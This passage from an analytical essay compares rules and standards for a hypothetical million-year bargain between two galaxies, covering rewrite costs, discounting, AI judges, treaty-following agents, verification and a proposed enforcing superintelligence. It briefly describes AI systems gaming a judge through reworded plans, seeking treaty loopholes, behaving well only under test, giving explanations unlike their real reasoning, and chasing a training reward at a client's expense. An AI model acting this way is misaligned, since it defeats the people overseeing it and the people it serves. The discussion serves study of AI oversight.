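The length of the agreement now makes little difference to the choice, because an agreement that lasts ten times as long has ten times as many acts but also needs about ten times as many rewrites. The choice depends on the number of similar acts between one break and the next. With the earlier figures, where a standard costs an extra 7 per act, a new version of the rule is worth writing only if it will govern more than about 142,857 acts.

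| Average time between breaks | One account a year | One account a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 1,000 acts: standard cheaper | 365,000 acts: rule cheaper |
| 10,000 years | 10,000 acts: standard cheaper | 3.65 million acts: rule cheaper |
| 200,000 years | 200,000 acts: rule cheaper | 73 million acts: rule cheaper |

This can reverse the earlier result that a rule is cheaper for yearly energy accounts. If the definition has to be rewritten every 10,000 years or so, each galaxy would spend about 100,000,000 on rewrites over the full term, while a standard would cost an extra 7,000,000. The rule would still be cheaper if, after the two men had split the cost of the original definition, each repair cost less than about 65,000. Adding black holes to a list of energy sources might cost no more than that, but replacing the whole definition would probably cost more.

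Precedent changes the comparison again, because the enforcer has to answer each question only once between breaks, at an extra cost of 700. If every break wipes out the precedents along with the definition, a rule is worth rewriting in a galaxy only if more than about 1,429 separate questions would otherwise come up there before the next break. With yearly accounts and 10,000 years between breaks, only about 100 disputes arise, so the standard stays cheaper. Daily accounts would produce about 36,500 disputes. Without precedent, the rule would then be far cheaper, but if those disputes raised only 500 separate questions, answering each once would cost an extra 350,000, and the standard would still be cheaper.

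A fair comparison of the standard with a detailed definition has to allow partial repairs to both. A break may leave most precedents standing, which would make the standard even less work to maintain, but it may also leave most of the definition standing.

Landes and Posner found some evidence that courts replace precedents as old ones lose their value. Across 21 combinations of court and subject, a 10 percent higher depreciation rate was associated with about 7 percent more new precedents relative to the existing stock. They call this result preliminary because the sample is small and they left out other factors that may affect how many precedents courts produce.

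All of this assumes that the enforcer notices the break promptly. If a definition breaks every 10,000 years and the enforcer takes 1,000 years to notice, the parties will live under a broken definition for about a tenth of the time.

### When nobody can rewrite it

If Earl and Andy don't trust a local enforcer to rewrite their terms, they write the definition once, for 1,000,000, and bear a loss on every account after it breaks. At a break rate of one in 10,000, about 1,980,000 of the 2,000,000 accounts would come after the break. The rule saves 13,000,000 compared with a standard, so it is worth having only if applying the broken definition costs them less than about 6.6 per account, which is little more than 1 percent of the cost of a hearing. Andy's discovery about black holes would surely cost Earl more than that.

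At a break rate of one in 9.5 million, only about 102,000 accounts come after the break on average. The rule then leaves the parties better off even if they lose up to about 128 on each of those accounts.

The number of acts decides Kaplow's comparison, but it matters much less here. Each additional act lowers the cost per act of writing the rule, but most additional acts also add a loss under the broken definition. With enough acts, the writing cost per act becomes negligible, and the drafter only has to compare the extra cost of applying a standard, 7 per act, with the average loss per act from a definition that may have broken. For a ban on torture, that loss could be enormous, so a definition that nobody can correct would need to be extremely reliable.

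### Standards can drift

In the discussion so far, the enforcer of a standard has always found the right answer. Over a million years, though, the enforcer's own understanding of "torture" or of who counts as Earl could drift from what the parties meant. Landes and Posner describe judges who replace earlier precedents to bring the law closer to their own views of good policy. They looked for this in the US Supreme Court of the 1960s, which had a reputation for it. They compared citations from 1960 with citations from 1974 and 1975. Supreme Court precedents seemed to depreciate slightly faster in the later sample, but the differences were not statistically significant.

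A standard may also change its form. In *Uncertainty, Chaos, and the Torts Process*, Johnston (1991) argues that accident law moves in "ceaseless oscillation, from rules to balancing and back again", where balancing is a standard under which the court weighs all the considerations in each case. On his theory, uncertainty about the law affects how people behave and which disputes they take to court, and those disputes reshape the law. If enforcers behave this way, a term that Earl and Andy sign as a standard could operate for long periods as a rule that neither of them wrote.

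The drift rate, *d*, is the chance per year that an enforcer's application of a standard stops serving the standard's purpose. If nobody corrects the enforcer, the probability that the standard is still applied faithfully after *T* years is exp(−*dT*). The same formula gives the probability that a definition still fits, with its break rate in place of *d*. If *d* is one in 100,000 and the break rate is one in 10,000, the standard would be applied faithfully for about 10 percent of the term and the definition would fit for about 1 percent. If both kinds of failure cost the same, the standard's advantage is limited to about 180,000 of the 2,000,000 accounts. The standard then justifies its extra expense only if each failure costs more than about 72, compared with 6.6 when the enforcer never drifts.

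However, drift might not be permanent. An enforcer that has gone wrong may correct itself by consulting the records of what the parties wanted. If it goes wrong once in 1,000 years on average and takes 100 years to recover, it will be wrong about 9 percent of the time, whether the agreement lasts 10,000 years or a million. A standard with a high drift rate and reliable correction can therefore do far better than one that drifts rarely but never recovers. If changing circumstances make a fixed definition wrong and nobody may rewrite it, it stays wrong unless the old circumstances happen to return.

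### Discounting later costs

Economists usually give future costs less weight than present ones. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, a cost of 20,000 units in year 1,000 counts for about as much as a cost of 1 unit now. Almost everything that happens during a million-year agreement would then have no effect on how to draft it.

Discounting also favours standards, because the cost of writing a rule comes at the start. The energy accounts cost an extra 14 a year under a standard. That adds up to 14,000,000 over the full term, but at a 1 percent discount rate it is worth only about 1,400 today, far less than the 1,000,000 needed to write a rule. A rule would pay for itself only if the two men produced more than about 1,429 accounts a year between them, or roughly two a day each. However, discounting also helps rules by making obsolescence hardly matter. A definition with a break rate of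 one in 10,000 would fit for about 99 percent of the term, with each year weighted by the discount rate.

Whether Earl and Andy should discount depends on why they would do it. One reason is that resources saved today can be invested and grow. That may be true for a few centuries, but growth of 1 percent a year for 10,000 years would multiply them by about 10⁴³, so this reason cannot justify a constant rate for a million years. They could also discount for the chance that the bargain collapses early. If that chance is one in 100,000 a year, a cost in year 1,000 would still count for 99 percent as much as the same cost today.

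A third reason for discounting would be that the parties care less about what happens later. Applied to the ban on torture, a 1 percent discount rate would make a mind's pain in year 1,000 matter about 20,000 times less than the same pain today. Anyone who believed that would have little reason to ask for a million-year ban. It seems more sensible to discount drafting and hearing costs for as long as the parties can earn a return, and to count suffering equally whenever it occurs.

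### Waiting before writing the definition

The parties might also start with a standard and write the definition later. Parisi, Fon and Ghei (2004), in *The value of waiting in lawmaking*, compare passing a law to investing in a machine. Lawmakers cannot recover their costs if the law proves useless, they don't know how much good it will do, and they can usually put the decision off. Fagan and Khan, in *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules*, summarise the model as favouring delay when the costs are sunk, the legal environment is becoming more certain, the value of the rule is rising and its short-term benefits are small. Parisi, Fon and Ghei also allow that lawmakers may learn something by putting the law into effect, which is a reason not to wait.

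Vague wording also keeps options open. *Real Options Theory for Law Makers* (Obidzinski and Deffains, 2006) treats a law's precision as a measure of its flexibility, and finds that the more precise a law would be, the more lawmakers gain by waiting to write it. Earl and Andy therefore have the most to gain by waiting to define a term like "usable energy", for which they would eventually want an exact test.

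Suppose there is an even chance that new technology will make any current definition of usable energy unworkable within a century, and that energy technology will then stabilize. If the men write the definition now, they pay 1,000,000 and have an even chance of paying it again, for an expected total of 1,500,000. If they rely on a standard for the first century, they pay an extra 1,400 for 200 accounts and then 1,000,000 for a definition that should last, which saves almost 500,000 on average.

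But that saving depends on whether they can still write the definition together when the century is over. If they have already parted, each galaxy has to write its own, and waiting costs 2,001,400. That is more than the expected cost of writing a shared definition now, which is 2,000,000 with an even chance that both galaxies must later replace it. Any waiting should therefore be done before the first probes leave.

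Waiting to write a definition helps only if it also brings better information or more stable conditions. If the break rate is constant, a definition written in 100 years is as likely to break in its first century as one written today, so a definition that isn't worth writing now won't be worth writing then.

Delay can also discourage preparation. Fagan and Khan model a government that plans measures against a coming crisis, such as a sea wall. People invest in making the measures work if they expect them soon, but may move away if they think the wall will come too late. Similarly, if the agreement only promised to define a copy of Earl at some later date, Andy might put off building the machines to run the copies until he knew what they would have to do.

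## How AI drafters and judges alter the costs

The examples so far have used costs like those of a human legal system, where writing a rule is a large project and every hearing under a standard costs an extra 500. Earl and Andy would probably have AI systems draft their terms, advise them and decide their disputes, and each job would then cost less. Whether this favours rules or standards depends on which cost falls most, because cheaper drafting helps the case for rules and cheaper judgment helps the case for standards.

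### Cheaper hearings, advice and drafting

Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), who are selling an automated arbitration service, say in *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* that it cuts the cost of resolving a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000. Suppose that *e*, the extra cost of a hearing under a standard, also falls tenfold, from 500 to 50. In the earlier example, the extra cost of hearings about the 2,000,000 energy accounts would then fall from 10,000,000 to 1,000,000, which is what the two men would pay to write the rule. The rule would lose nearly all its advantage on the term that had suited it best.

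Advice should get cheaper too. In *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation*, published in Law & Liberty, the legal scholar John McGinnis argues that standards lose some of their disadvantage as computers get better at finding the law and predicting how courts will apply it. If the judge is an AI, anyone with a copy of it could get a ruling before acting. In the earlier example, Andy predicted the enforcer's decisions correctly 70 percent of the time. With a copy, he might predict nearly all of them, but he could also cheat by rewording the same plan until the copy approved it.

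*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) points out that AI systems can search very long documents quickly, so treaties could be far more detailed. A treaty could set separate obligations for a single military base or undersea cable, close loopholes that the drafters found by attacking their own text, and include rules that take effect only if a particular technology appears. Earl and Andy could use a conditional rule like this for black holes, but only if somebody thought of black holes beforehand. The paper also warns that a longer text may contain more ambiguities and contradictions, and that states may lack the time or the will to negotiate one.

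With the earlier figures, and with everybody buying advice, the break-even point moves as follows:

| What becomes ten times cheaper | Cost of writing the rule | Extra cost of a standard per act | Rule is cheaper above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000,000 | 7 | 142,857 acts |
| Hearings | 1,000,000 | 2.5 | 400,000 acts |
| Hearings and advice | 1,000,000 | 0.7 | 1,428,571 acts |
| Drafting | 100,000 | 7 | 14,286 acts |
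| All three | 100,000 | 0.7 | 142,857 acts |

If all three costs fall by the same proportion, the break-even point doesn't move. But an equal fall is unlikely, because part of the cost of writing a rule is haggling. Suppose haggling accounts for 600,000 of the 1,000,000 and AI doesn't reduce it. Making the rest of the drafting ten times cheaper then lowers the total only to 640,000. If hearings and advice also become ten times cheaper, the rule pays for itself only above about 914,000 acts. AI negotiators might shorten the haggling, but Earl would still have to decide what he could accept.

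### A command for every situation

*The Death of Rules and Standards* (Casey and Niblett, 2017) argues that technology will make it unnecessary to choose between rules and standards. In this scheme, the legislature states only a goal, such as the best balance of road safety and travel time. Machines predict the effects of different kinds of conduct and use the predictions to turn the goal into a vast catalogue of simple commands, which Casey and Niblett call "micro-directives". Each person receives the command that fits the situation before having to act. In an example that Eliot (2020) quotes in *Robustness and Overcoming Brittleness of AI-Enabled Legal Micro-Directives*, a dashboard tells a driver with 12 years' experience to stay within 51.2 miles per hour on a wet Tuesday afternoon. The driver gets the certainty of a rule, and the legislature does no more drafting than it would for a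 standard.

Under this scheme, a machine settles the content after the legislature has finished but before the driver acts, so by Kaplow's test of timing, the driver is following a rule. But Earl and Andy have to decide at signing what to agree to, and at that point they would have only a goal and a machine for working out what it implies. That amounts to an intent clause, with very good advice on what it means.

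Casey and Niblett accept that people must still set the goal, but this may be harder than it sounds. To arrive at 51.2, the machine needs a figure for how many minutes of travel time are worth a given risk of death, which a legislature that writes "drive reasonably" never has to state. Similarly, to calculate how much energy Andy should give each copy of Earl, a machine needs Earl's preference between ten copies living well and a thousand living modestly. The parties can fix that trade-off at signing or leave it to the machine, so they must again choose between a rule and a standard when they write the goal.

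The machine may also have to issue commands for situations unlike any in its training data. The legal technologist John Nay gives an imaginary example in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023). A client tells an AI financial adviser to maximise her chance of having a minimum comfortable amount of wealth at retirement. Her holdings grow steadily, but when she retires she finds that selling them would destroy their price. The adviser had built up wealth on paper because its training rewarded that. Eliot lists brittleness of this general kind among the weaknesses that could undermine micro-directives. A driver also cannot tell a well-founded command from a guess, since the dashboard shows both to one decimal place. Traffic systems can at least learn from records of many millions of journeys, but there are no such records for hedonium, because nobody has run it yet.

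Even simple rules can produce different results when different people turn them into software. Nay cites an experiment in which 52 programmers each automated the same speed limits and ran their programs on the same driving data. The programs differed significantly in the number and type of citations they issued.

### Standards that a system has already learned

Nay thinks that AI reverses the usual costs of rules and standards. He argues that an AI system needs a lot of training to learn a standard but little effort to use it afterwards, because the system can apply it to situations that nobody listed. For the client with the unsaleable wealth, he would add "serve as a fiduciary to me" to her instructions. A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee or company director, whom the law requires to act in another person's interests. The added words refer the system to hundreds of thousands of past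 court decisions about what a fiduciary may do.

Nay tested language models on thousands of examples built from US court opinions to find out whether they had learned the standard. A model from 2020 scored 27 percent, worse than guessing, while OpenAI's two latest models at the time scored 73 and 78 percent. Models have kept improving at legal work since then. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 never got above a B on law school exams in 2022, while the company's later o3 model received several A+ grades.

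In Kaplow's terms, Nay has moved much of the cost of a standard to the start. Developers pay for training once, before anyone acts, and can share the cost among all the system's users. The saving depends on having past decisions to train on. Courts have decided many cases about torture, so an enforcer trained on them would start with substantial guidance on the third term of the bargain. It would have no cases on what makes something a copy of Earl. Nay suggests updating the training with the latest decisions, but in Andromeda those would be the enforcer's own, and training on them could reinforce its mistakes.

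### How language models have applied legal texts

Eric Posner, who doubted that legislatures could use Kaplow's model, has since compared AI systems with human judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had already tested on 31 US federal judges. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but how sympathetic the defendant seemed did not. In this respect, the model resembled law students more than professional judges.

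In a later study, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 and 61 federal judges a case about a passenger hurt in a traffic accident after accepting a ride from a friend. They varied whether the governing law was a rule or a standard, how sympathetic the parties were, and where the accident happened. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, according to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* The judges made mistakes under both the rule and the standard. They followed the law somewhat more often under the rule, but the difference was not statistically significant.

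GPT-5's perfect score suggests that an AI judge can apply some standards as reliably as it applies rules, which removes one traditional reason for preferring rules. However, Posner and Saran could score the responses only because the law supplied a correct answer, and Earl and Andy want a standard mainly for questions that nobody has answered yet. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that Posner still doubts AI will replace human judges soon.

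He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) studied vaguer texts in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. They reworded 56 principles from the "constitution" that the AI company Anthropic wrote to guide its Claude models, turning each into a requirement for a chatbot's response. Five openly available models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families then judged whether responses in real conversations complied. For 20 of the 56 principles, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the requirement to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the figure was above 85 percent. Telling all five models to use the same method of interpretation, such as reading the words narrowly or following their purpose, usually reduced the disagreement, though the best method varied by principle.

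They also tried rewriting five principles that had proved especially open to different readings. One model applied each principle using 12 methods of interpretation, and a smaller model revised the wording to bring the answers closer together. The researchers measured disagreement in a conversation by

*D* = −Σ *P*(*y*) log *P*(*y*),

where *P*(*y*) is the share of readings that give the answer *y*. The measure is zero when all the readings agree and highest when they split evenly. For a principle about torture, the average over 5,000 conversations fell from 0.265 to 0.027. The original required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, while the new version says only that it must not "promote or condone" it. Most of the seven people who checked the change saw no substantial shift in meaning. Yet a response that never mentions torture satisfies the new wording and arguably fails the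 old one. Earl could lose a good deal in an edit like that.

This kind of testing makes drafting cheaper and more reliable. Diver thought it would be expensive to judge a draft by asking many people to apply it to hypothetical cases, but a drafter can now run thousands of cases through several models. The work by He and colleagues covers what Diver called transparency, which is whether readers agree with each other, but not congruence. They acknowledge that more consistent readings may not match what the drafter meant.

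Other researchers have found that a single model may give inconsistent answers. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that models' judgments matched people's only weakly or moderately, and that changing a question's format could lead a model to a completely different conclusion about a legal text. Andy's trick of redescribing his plan would work well on such a judge. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* describes a larger study in which Carissa Chen put 100 questions of historical interpretation to 16 commercial models in more than 800,000 queries. Chen found that the same model might answer the same question differently a few months later.

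Companies have since released stronger models, which may be more consistent. Earl and Andy could also partly address the problem Chen found by storing one version of a model and never updating it. Its answers would change much less, but it would have no information about discoveries made after signing, and the parties want a standard largely so that the enforcer can take such discoveries into account.

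Models can also resemble people in ways that a drafter might not expect. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a study of how jurors decide whether someone was negligent in not taking a precaution. Jurors give more weight to how common the precaution is than to its costs and benefits, although most scholars would do the opposite. Language models weigh these factors as jurors do. If Earl and Andy told a language model enforcing their agreement to require "reasonable" care for the copies, it might look for a common practice where none exists.

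### AI agents that follow treaties

In all of these experiments, a model judges conduct from outside. Maas and Olasunkanmi propose that the AI systems taking the actions make the judgment themselves. States would agree on a treaty and deploy AI agents that carry out their governments' instructions unless doing so would breach it. Designers would build the agents to treat the treaty's text as a limit on what they may do, so compliance would not depend on the agents respecting the treaty or fearing punishment. States could then rely less on intrusive inspections of each other, and a government could not use its agents to break the treaty and later deny having ordered it.

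For Earl and Andy, such agents would change *p*, the chance that an act leads to enforcement. In the earlier example, one energy account in 100 led to a hearing, whereas a treaty-following agent would check every account before completing it. If each check cost an extra 5 under a standard, checking all 2,000,000 accounts would cost an extra 10,000,000, the same as the original hearings. Checking every account therefore saves money only if a check costs less than a hundredth as much as a hearing. That seems achievable for software, and where the act is torture, preventing it is worth far more than penalizing it later.

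Prevention also makes mistakes more consequential. O'Keefe and colleagues note that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws. Casey and Niblett worried about a related use of micro-directives, in which medical equipment switches itself off whenever surgery would count as negligent. A doctor who knew the machine was wrong could not override it.

The agents would also need a way to interpret the treaty. The usual method comes from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, which tells interpreters to read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in the light of its object and purpose. Maas and Olasunkanmi think that AI agents could apply much of this, but they leave several questions open:

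- **Whose side should an agent take?** A neutral judge looks for the best reading, while a government's lawyer looks for a defensible one that suits the government. States may want agents that behave like their lawyers, but then each side's agents would follow a slightly different treaty.
- **What evidence should it trust?** The Convention also directs interpreters to look at how the parties have applied the treaty since signing it. A party could plant false records of this practice to change how agents read the text.
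- **How widely should it search?** Other rules of international law may bear on a term, and an agent could spend enormous amounts of computing on finding them all.
- **Does the treaty bind it at all?** An agent looking for loopholes might reason that treaties bind states and that it is not a state. The drafters could close this gap by naming the agents in the text.

The Convention lets parties give terms a special meaning, so states could write their own rules of interpretation. They could also set up a tribunal to settle disputed readings, and ask it to rule on hypothetical cases before real ones arise. Maas and Olasunkanmi accept that a tribunal might drift from what the states intended. They also consider current AI agents too unreliable for the scheme, which they designed for more capable ones.

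### What stays expensive

When AI makes drafting, advice and hearings all ten times cheaper, the number of acts needed to justify a rule stays the same. But cheaper AI can still make a standard the better choice if nobody can correct the rule. With a break rate of one in 10,000, the earlier definition of usable energy was worth having only if applying it after it broke cost the parties less than about 6.6 per account. At a tenth of the price, the rule saves only 1,300,000 in total, so that limit falls to about 0.66, but the harm to Earl when Andy leaves out the energy from black holes doesn't shrink. As judgment becomes nearly free, the parties should care less about what each form costs to run and more about whether the definition or the enforcer is more likely to go wrong.

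Cheap judgment doesn't help Earl and Andy agree on what they want. Ambiguous wording can help a law pass, as He and colleagues point out, because each legislator can expect a court to adopt the meaning he or she prefers. Earl and Andy could likewise sign a ban on torture while privately disagreeing about whether it covers a second of severe pain. Expensive hearings might give them a reason to settle the point first. If the judge charged nothing, they would be more tempted to leave it unsettled, and one of them would get a bargain he never meant to make.

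The two men also need predictions at different times. Andy can consult the judge whenever he is about to act, but Earl has to decide at signing whether to accept a million years of its rulings. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that negotiating parties could test AI agents until both sides accept the agents' interpretations. If each ruling cost little, Earl could test the judge on millions of hypothetical cases before signing. He would learn a lot about how it treats the kinds of mind he can imagine, but much less about how it treats others.

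Earl would also want to know why the judge decides as it does, but its written reasons may not reveal this. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe tests by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, in which language models correctly explained how to identify a rule of customary international law. When the researchers asked how the models had reached their own answers, it emerged that they had drawn on a general search of the literature rather than using that method. Human judges can also give reasons that are not their real ones, and lawyers assess them partly by their consistency from case to case. Earl could check an AI judge's consistency very easily, but he could not rule out that it behaves well only during tests, and he will have no way to test it again once Andy's probe has left.

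## Checking and enforcing terms across great distances and times

Once Andy's probe has left, Earl can no longer make him keep the bargain. Enforcement has to come from arrangements they made beforehand, and it can cover only what somebody in Andromeda can check. This affects how to write each term, because fixed definitions and intent clauses require different evidence and different abilities in the enforcer.

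### Knowing about a breach and proving it

Economists who study contracts call a fact observable if the parties can see it, and verifiable if they can also prove it to a court at acceptable cost. Scott and Triantis (2006), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, quote the economist Oliver Hart's example of his own book. The book's quality is observable because anyone can read it and judge. But if Hart's royalties had depended on quality, neither he nor his publisher could have proved in a dispute whether the book met the agreed standard. They instead tied the royalties to things like sales, which a court can count.

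Hart and his publisher both know more about the book than a court would, whereas Earl would know less about Andy's computers than an enforcer in Andromeda. The enforcer could inspect them, while Earl would see only light that left them long ago. Forethought points out that, from space, computers running hedonium would plausibly look much the same as computers running copies of Earl. An enforcer on the spot may therefore be able to verify a fact that one of the parties cannot observe.

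| Term | What Earl might detect from Earth | What an enforcer in Andromeda would inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Andy runs copies of Earl | Heat from computers of some kind | The programs, compared with a record of Earl |
| Andy commits a tenth of his usable energy | Perhaps his total energy use, from missing starlight and waste heat | Power sources, storage and the machines they supply |
| Andy permits no torture | Nothing | What is happening inside every mind |
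| The bargain lasts a million years | The dates on Andy's messages | A clock |

### Paying to write a term or paying to prove a breach

Scott and Triantis note that real contracts contain a lot of vague wording. In a database of 24,965 contracts, 17 percent contained a "best efforts" term and 53 percent used the word "reasonable". Many contract theorists had predicted that parties would avoid such wording because breaches of it are so hard to prove.

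Scott and Triantis build on Kaplow's comparison. Vague wording saves money at the "front end" of a contract, when the parties negotiate and draft, but costs more at the "back end", in court. The parties pay the back-end cost only for the situation that arises, and they may avoid it by settling. Scott and Triantis add that a court never sees a party perform, so it relies on evidence about proxies, which are facts that stand in for performance.

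If a contract requires a widget that weighs ten pounds, the parties have already chosen weight as the proxy, and the court only has to decide whether to believe the seller's evidence of the weight or the buyer's. If the contract instead requires a widget of "merchantable" quality, the court must first decide which facts, possibly including weight, show that a widget is merchantable. Choosing between a rule and a standard therefore determines who picks the proxies, and when. Scott and Triantis expect parties to write precise terms where a proxy is likely to stay accurate whatever happens, and vague terms where its accuracy depends on what happens. On that view, Earl and Andy have a better case for fixing how to measure energy than for fixing the signs of suffering, which may differ completely from one kind of mind to another.

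Scott and Triantis also think economists exaggerate the cost of proof. In a lawsuit, each side brings the evidence that helps it, the side telling the truth can usually find evidence more cheaply, and the court only has to decide which account is more likely. In Andromeda, though, Earl would not be there to argue his side. He could send an AI advocate on the probe, or rely on his copies to complain if Andy ran them badly. But if Andy ran no copies, none would exist to complain, and if he did run them, he could control what they knew.

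One remedy is to make Andy prove that he has kept his word. Scott and Triantis describe how the law does this for damaged freight. If a shipper shows that the first carrier received the goods in good condition and the last one delivered them damaged, the court presumes that the last carrier damaged them unless it proves otherwise. Parties can write similar burdens into their own contracts. These burdens work best when honest proof is cheap and false proof is expensive. Suppose that records of genuine copies cost Andy 10 a year to produce, and convincing forgeries cost 10,000. Cheating would pay only if it saved him more than 9,990 a year, even if the forgeries always fooled the enforcer. Over a million years, though, Andy could develop better forging tools, which would lower that threshold.

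Thomas, in *Rational Contract Design*, objects that practising lawyers have hardly heard of this theory and that it ignores how parties usually negotiate. The theory seems to assume that the two sides work out together which wording costs least in total, but each side may care mainly about its own costs. Andy might ask for a vague term on the quality of the copies because he expects a lenient enforcer, and Earl might accept it to get the deal done. Vague wording in a draft is therefore weak evidence that the parties found it cheaper overall.

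### When an unreliable court is good enough

Scott and Triantis draw on *Judicial Competence and the Interpretation of Incomplete Contracts* (1994), an article by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. Hadfield rejected the assumption that a court either can or cannot verify a fact. She argued that courts vary in how often they make mistakes, and that a vague term can be worth having even if the court that applies it is often wrong.

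Scott and Triantis explain this with an agent who has promised to invest $60 in a venture but would rather invest $30. The court gets only a rough indication of what the agent did. Suppose it finds a breach 70 percent of the time when the agent invested $30, and 20 percent of the time when the agent invested $60. Keeping the promise costs the agent another $30 and lowers the chance of paying damages by 50 percentage points, so damages must exceed $60 to make the agent comply. If the court made no mistakes, damages of just over $30 would be enough. Parties who know roughly how often the court goes wrong can allow for it when they set the damages. But if the court is equally likely to find a breach whatever the agent does, no amount of damages will make the agent comply.

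Where performance is a matter of degree, uncertainty can also make people too cautious, like the doctors in Kaplow's example. The agent might invest $61 or more to be safe. As Scott and Triantis present it, Hadfield showed that this excess may do less harm than the shortfall that would occur without the term, and that the cost of the extra effort limits the excess. The parties should therefore compare the improvement in conduct with the cost of enforcement, and count any excess caution as a partial loss.

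For the ban on torture, excess caution might be a good thing. Andy would lose some harmless ways of running minds if he stayed well clear of the line, but crossing it by mistake could be terrible. For the copies of Earl, excess caution could be wasteful, because Andy might refuse them useful improvements.

Vague terms can also benefit people outside the contract. The economist Giacomo Ponzetto and a co-author argue that "the optimal contract is vague, even if courts are very imperfect," in a working paper quoted in Improbable Research's *‘Optimally Vague’ contracts and their benefits to society* (2018). Disputes over vague clauses produce precedents, which let later parties write more complete contracts. Rulings on Andy's conduct could help others in Andromeda, but Earl would be paying for guidance he could never use.

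### Which evidence lasts a million years

Some physical evidence lasts far longer than Earl and Andy need. In 1972, French scientists noticed that uranium from Oklo, in Gabon, contained less uranium-235 than expected. They concluded that a natural nuclear reactor had run in the rock nearly two billion years ago, and researchers have since estimated how much energy it released. An enforcer could similarly use spent fuel to work out how much energy Andy had drawn from a reactor, but not what he had used it for.

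Computing leaves much less behind. When a computer overwrites its memory, the old contents disperse as heat, and in practice nobody could recover them. If Andy tortured a mind for an hour in year 400,000 and then reused the memory, an inspector who examined the computer the next year would find no evidence of it.

Written and digital records last only if someone maintains them. Suppose each copy of a record has a one in 1,000 chance of being lost each year. A single copy has practically no chance of lasting a million years. If someone keeps three copies that fail independently and replaces any lost copies every year, the chance of losing all three in the same year is one in a billion, and the record has a 99.9 percent chance of lasting a million years.

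A surviving record may be false because somebody has replaced every copy. A digital signature reveals tampering only while nobody can forge it, and we can't safely assume that any present-day signature will withstand a million years of progress in code-breaking. It would be safer to spread the copies among people with opposing interests, each of whom would gain by exposing a forgery. Within Andromeda, that requires people Andy doesn't control.

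Drafters can reduce how long the evidence has to last. If the enforcer checks each energy account when it falls due, the meter readings need to last only until then. Evidence of torture also needs to last only briefly if the enforcer watches minds as they run. But a fixed definition of a copy of Earl needs a scan that survives the whole million years, because the enforcer has to compare every new copy with it. An intent clause needs an even larger archive, with records of what the parties wanted and enough of their language and circumstances for a later reader to understand those records.

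### Why threats of retaliation fail

People often keep agreements because the other side will stop cooperating if they don't. But Earl would hear of a breach long after the bargain had ended, when he had no cooperation left to withdraw. Forethought's figure of 2 million years for the delay is a little low, since Andromeda is about 2.5 million light-years away.

Suppose Earl's hedonium is worth 2 a year to Andy, and running the copies costs Andy 1 a year. Andy gains 1,000,000 over the full term if he keeps the bargain, but 2,000,000 if he cheats from the first day, because Earl will have performed his entire side before he learns of the cheating.

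A longer agreement wouldn't solve this. With the same figures, Earl would stop after 2.5 million years, by which time Andy would have received 5,000,000 for nothing. Keeping the bargain would beat that only if it ran for more than 5 million years. Even then, Andy could perform until the last 2.5 million years and then cheat safely. Earl could foresee this and would have no reason to perform in those years either, so the threat to stop would no longer deter cheating in the years before them, and so on back to the start. The bargain could also collapse for some other reason. If the chance of that were one in 100,000 a year, the figure used earlier, the bargain would have about a one in 70 billion chance of lasting long enough for Earl to hear of the first breach.

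Enforcement through reputation is no quicker, since Forethought notes that news of a breach might take even longer to reach others who could trade with Andy. It concludes that enforcement has to be local, and that for the worst kinds of harm it has to come before the act, because punishment afterwards would be useless.

### A nightwatchman on every probe

The essay, published in August 2026, proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry an artificial superintelligence to enforce a short universal code of law. It takes the idea from a passing remark in *AI 2040*'s supplement on space governance. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a government limited to protecting people and property and enforcing contracts.

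The code would mainly aim to stop colonists from seizing others' resources or wasting them in a race to expand, from doing anything that could destroy the universe, and from creating suffering on an astronomical scale. To enforce the code, the nightwatchman would need enough power that nobody in its star system could defeat it. It would monitor industrial construction and the creation of new superintelligences, audit how people use computing power, and stop any probe from leaving without a copy of the nightwatchman on board. It might also collect taxes for public goods.

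The nightwatchman could also enforce contracts, though this role is optional. Parties in different star systems could name it as the enforcer of their agreement, which would make bargains like Earl and Andy's possible. Earl would have to trust the nightwatchman in Andromeda instead of Andy.

Legitimate authorities could send the nightwatchmen updates, for example to add a prohibition that everyone had voted for or to warn of a newly discovered way to destroy the universe. Such updates would do little for this bargain, because one sent from Earth on the day the bargain began would reach Andromeda 1.5 million years after the bargain ended.

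Forethought concedes several drawbacks besides the danger of locking in a bad code. If the nightwatchmen were all identical, a single bug could affect every colony at once, but a variety of designs would raise the chance that at least one was faulty. Some people would find the surveillance incompatible with freedom or privacy. Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect each other, but admits that this would leave nobody to prevent suffering afterwards. Without strong guarantees that a nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code, Forethought would probably oppose the idea.

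Those guarantees are easier to imagine for a fixed definition than for an intent clause. According to the essay, formally verified software, which is mathematically proven to meet its specification, might help make the nightwatchman reliable. Engineers could prove that a program compares the energy Andy supplied with a tenth of his total and acts on the result, although they would also have to secure the meters. To prove that a program applies a ban on torture as Earl and Andy meant it, somebody would first have to specify exactly what they meant, which would require the fixed definition that the two men had chosen not to write.

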